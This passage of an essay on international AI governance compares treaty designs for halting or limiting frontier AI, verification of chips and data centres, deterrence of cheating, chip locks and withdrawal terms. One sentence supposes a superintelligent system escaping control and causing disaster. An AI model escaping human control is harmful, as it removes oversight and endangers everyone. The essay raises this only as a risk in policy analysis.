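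This design gives up fewer of AI's benefits than a general halt, but it depends on tests that are still unreliable. A small change in a question's wording can substantially alter a model's score. Scholefield and colleagues cite the British institute's view that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. A developer could also contest a pause, because a good score on biology questions does not prove that a model could help an amateur make a weapon.

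Who does the testing is also a problem, because institutes might get full access only to models from their own country and would then have to accept one another's results. An American institute would decide whether an American company had to stop, and China would have to trust that decision.

| | MIRI's halt | Agency and chip controls | Conditional treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main duty** | Ban large training runs and some research | Regulate frontier developers to an agreed standard | Pause models that fail safety tests |
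| **Verification** | Inspectors at data centres, plus American and Chinese intelligence | Agency checks on national regulators, and a chip registry | Tests by safety institutes, audits and tracking of chips |
| **Response to breach** | More monitoring, loss of chips, sanctions, then sabotage or force | Loss of access to advanced chips | The government makes the developer pause |
| **Final enforcer** | Any party acting alone; for each superpower, mainly the other | Governments that control chip exports | Each government, over its own developers |

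### Checking what a rival does with its chips

All three designs depend on access to information that AI companies guard closely. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) reviewed the available verification methods and interviewed 18 specialists for *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND. Inspectors would have to confirm that a company's declared work is accurately described, that this work follows the rules, that its known data centres are used for nothing else, and that there are no hidden data centres. A state that wants to cheat will look for the weakest of these checks.

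Suppose American inspectors are checking China, while Chinese inspectors do the same in the United States.

1. **Count the chips.** Sales and customs records show how many chips each manufacturer made and who bought them. Chips sold before tracking began, smuggled chips and chips from an undeclared factory could be missing from the count. Taiwan could admit inspectors without joining the treaty, as it already does for its nuclear sites under an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA.
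2. **Find the data centres.** Satellites can see large buildings and the heat they give off, and electricity records show unusual demand. Scher and colleagues think a site with 100,000 H100s would be hard to hide and that intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect groups of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.
3. **Work out what the chips are doing.** A photograph of a data centre cannot show whether it is answering customers' questions or training a new model. Its operator would have to declare its work. Inspectors could repeat random parts of the declared work on a computer that both sides trusted, and check that the results matched. They could also compare the site's power use with what the declared work should need.
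4. **Test the models.** Inspectors need to know that the model they are testing is the one the company trained or uses. Testing products on sale to the public would miss models that a company or an army keeps for its own use.
5. **Question the staff.** Researchers can report a secret project or contradict one another in interviews. Scher and colleagues put the number of researchers at the leading companies at around 5,000, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to frontier development. They would offer informants and their families asylum.

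Each side would also worry that inspectors might steal its models. The computers used for checking would therefore need protection against both governments, so that inspectors could learn whether a company had followed the rules without taking its code.

| Method | What could escape it | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, customs and financial records | Older or smuggled chips; secret factories | Usable now |
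| Satellites and electricity records | Small or scattered sites; the type of work | Usable now for large sites |
| Inspections | Sites nobody suspects | Usable now, if governments grant access |
| Interviews, informants and spying | A small, loyal team | Usable now, but results are uncertain |
| Power sensors and repeated calculations | Small jobs within the margin of error | Needs new devices and more research |
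| Devices that read traffic between chips | Disguised work; tampering | Needs new devices and more research |
| Security features inside chips | Flaws or hidden controls in the design | Needs more research and perhaps replacement chips |

Scholefield and colleagues rank the methods similarly, with customs and financial intelligence the most feasible and controls built into hardware the least. In the meantime, inspectors could require slow cables between chips. This cruder option might hinder training while still letting finished models run, because training, at least with the methods of 2025, requires chips to exchange data much faster.

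Baker and colleagues are fairly optimistic that several independent methods could eventually reinforce one another, but only for projects that use thousands of chips for months. MIRI's limits are much stricter. The drafters calculate that 2,000 H100s could perform the banned 10²⁴ operations in about six days. If sensors at a declared site with 100,000 H100s measured activity to within 5%, they could miss the work of 5,000 chips, which would pass the limit in less than three days. Inspectors could enforce a limit of 10²⁶ operations with less precise tools, but that limit would allow far more capable models.

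### Why a decisive lead weakens deterrence

Inspectors do not have to catch every breach if each one brings only a modest gain. Superintelligence could be different, because the first state to build it might gain an advantage that no later punishment could reverse.

Suppose a government values continued restraint by both sides at 30. If it starts a secret project and the other side catches it in time, punishment leaves it with 10. If the project succeeds, the government gets W. These figures are illustrative. If p is the chance of success, cheating is worth pW + 10(1 − p), and it pays when

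**p > 20 / (W − 10).**

The table shows how likely cheating must be to succeed before it is better than complying. It also shows how this threshold changes if a harsher punishment leaves the cheater with nothing, or a milder one leaves it with 25.

| Value of success (W) | Punishment leaves 0 | Punishment leaves 10 | Punishment leaves 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60% | 50% | 20% |
| 100 | 30% | 22% | 7% |
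| 1,000 | 3% | 2% | 0.5% |

If successful cheating is worth 100 and punishment leaves the cheat with 10, the other side must stop at least 78% of attempts to deter cheating. If success is worth 1,000, it must stop 98%, and harsher punishment lowers that only to 97%. In the fishing example, late discovery gave the cheat only a few good seasons. Here it might be useless, because the winner could be too strong to punish.

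The right-hand column represents a weak penalty, such as damage to reputation. Finke expects this to be the main restraint if neither great power can halt the other's AI development. A government that expected to dominate the world would hardly care about damage to its reputation.

This model leaves out several things. A government may be averse to risk, or doubt that a lead would be decisive. It may also suspect that its rival is already cheating, which makes restraint worth less than 30 and cheating more tempting. Most importantly, the model omits the danger that superintelligence would pose to everyone, including the state that built it. Suppose success is worth 1,000 nine times in ten, but one time in ten the system escapes control and causes a disaster valued at −10,000. Success is then worth −100 on average, so the government should not cheat even if it is certain nobody will find out.

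MIRI's proposal relies on governments reaching that conclusion. Scher and colleagues expect the political will to appear once leaders understand the risk. But an agreement could fail even if most officials on both sides were frightened, because a single government that believed it could control the technology could start a secret project. Better verification would help by making such a project less likely to succeed.

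### Chips that need a rival's consent

A more ambitious proposal would make the agreement difficult to breach. Scher and colleagues suggest that manufacturers could build a lock into every new AI chip, so that the chip worked only with the continuing approval of several parties. The chip might need a digital licence that expired every month, which the parties would renew as long as inspectors were satisfied. If a state shut out the inspectors or left the agreement, the others could refuse to renew, and its chips would stop working.

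Unlike ordinary retaliation, such a lock would take effect within weeks, before a secret project could finish, and would not require the other states to persuade voters to accept a trade war or a military risk. It could also give a small state leverage if its signature were one of those required, though neither superpower has an obvious reason to allow that.

Negotiators would have to decide whether either superpower could shut down the other's AI chips alone or whether both had to agree. If either could act alone, it could threaten to shut down the other's banks, hospitals and military systems during an unrelated crisis. If both had to agree, a government that broke the agreement could block the shutdown of its own chips. Letting each act alone might still be stable, because a government that used this power without good reason could expect the same in return. But the United States has about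 five times as much AI computing capacity as China, so it would lose more if each shut down the other's chips.

Nobody has shown that such locks would withstand a determined government with physical access to the chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that features secure against covert attacks by a state would take two to five years to develop, and in late 2025 they knew of no significant progress. Manufacturers would then need time to make new chips or modify old ones. China might also suspect that an American chip contained a hidden switch that only the United States could use. Baker and colleagues list checking a finished chip against its published design as an open problem.

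Locks would not restrict chips made without them. A state that had hidden 10,000 H100s without locks could pass MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations in little more than a day. Governments would therefore still need to find and count existing chips before they could rely on locks to prevent a breach.

Other kinds of prevention need less new technology. The two sides could install switches in each other's data centres that would permanently disable the chips, or put important data centres in third countries that could seize them if a party left. MIRI's drafters mention both options but leave them out of their exit terms to keep the deterrents to a minimum.

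### Leaving the agreement

Under MIRI's draft, a state could withdraw with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. During that year, it would have to disable or hand over its large groups of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment under supervision. The other parties could still use force against it afterwards if it tried to build superintelligence. A government that thought its survival was at stake would be unlikely to dismantle its data centres during the notice period. A working chip lock would matter most in this case because it would stop the departing state's hardware even if the state didn't cooperate.

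Finke recommends only four months' notice to guard against a different danger, that a state outside the agreement might obtain enough chips to match the leading members and begin building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a member that gave notice when the work began could resume larger training runs by the time the outsider was ready. If members had to wait a year, the outsider might overtake them while they were still bound.

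This reasoning addresses the threat from an outsider but not the threat members pose to one another. Finke's agreement limits the computing used for training but does not require anyone to give up chips. The United States already has large data centres, so it would not need four months to build one. It could prepare a training run during the notice period and start when the period ended. The estimate Finke uses put Chinese developers about seven months behind American ones, and four months' warning would not be enough to close that gap.

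Notice periods for withdrawal vary widely in past treaties. The 1991 START treaty required six months, its 2010 successor three months, and the Washington Naval Treaty two years. If no outsider could catch up, Finke would prefer to have no withdrawal clause, and he cites the relative success of the naval treaty. The treaty is weak support for this view because it let members leave after a minimum term, several navies exceeded its limits, and Japan gave notice to end it.

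He also proposes that the agreement itself should expire after five years. Before then, a new organisation would write the conditions for allowing larger training runs, covering loss of control, catastrophic misuse and social disruption. If governments could not agree, they could extend the limits for two years or let them end. An expiry date makes it easier for a cautious government to join. But if developers expected the limits to lapse, they could spend the final years preparing to expand, much as cooperation breaks down in a repeated game when the players know which round is the last.

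### Evasion, captured regulators and lost benefits

The two governments would not have to trust each other for an agreement to work. MIRI's draft agreement assumes that each would suspect the other of hiding chips, so both would keep their own intelligence operations running. The agreement's technical staff would have to pass everything they learned to both governments. American and Soviet negotiators reached agreements despite similar suspicion, though they were counting missiles, which are much easier to recognise than a forbidden calculation.

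Sceptics can fairly say that a determined state would evade the rules, perhaps by dividing its chips among many small sites or finding a training method that needs far fewer of them. Scher and colleagues reply that a large secret project would need many skilled people, any of whom might reveal it, and that legal bans would discourage most researchers. They concede that a few people with ordinary computers might pursue a different approach to AI. No inspection system in these proposals would reliably find such a group. The case for an agreement is therefore strongest if frontier AI continues to need enormous computing power, as Belfield assumes.

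Regulators could also become too close to the companies they oversee, or to politicians who want their country to win. This is a serious weakness of the conditional treaty, under which each country's institute might be the only one to examine its own developers' models closely. MIRI would address this by having both powers approve the larger permitted training runs and check data centres. A regulator too friendly to an American company would still have to satisfy Chinese inspectors, who would have good reason to look for violations.

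Rival inspectors offer less protection if both governments want the same thing. The two governments could agree to relax the limits, or use them to keep other countries behind, and no other party would have a vote. They could also abuse their new powers of surveillance over researchers and computing. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this risk but think that superintelligence would concentrate power far more, perhaps in the hands of ten people or fewer. That comparison depends on how likely superintelligence is, while the surveillance powers would exist from the first day of the agreement.

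The last objection is that a halt would delay medical treatments, scientific discoveries and economic growth. MIRI's draft would keep existing models in use and allow exceptions for specialised systems such as medical software and self-driving cars. It would still give up whatever more capable general models might have achieved. Its drafters acknowledge this, but they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction too great a risk to take for those gains. A government that thought the chance was far smaller could reasonably prefer the conditional treaty, but it would have to rely on its testers to recognise a dangerous model before the developer had finished training it.
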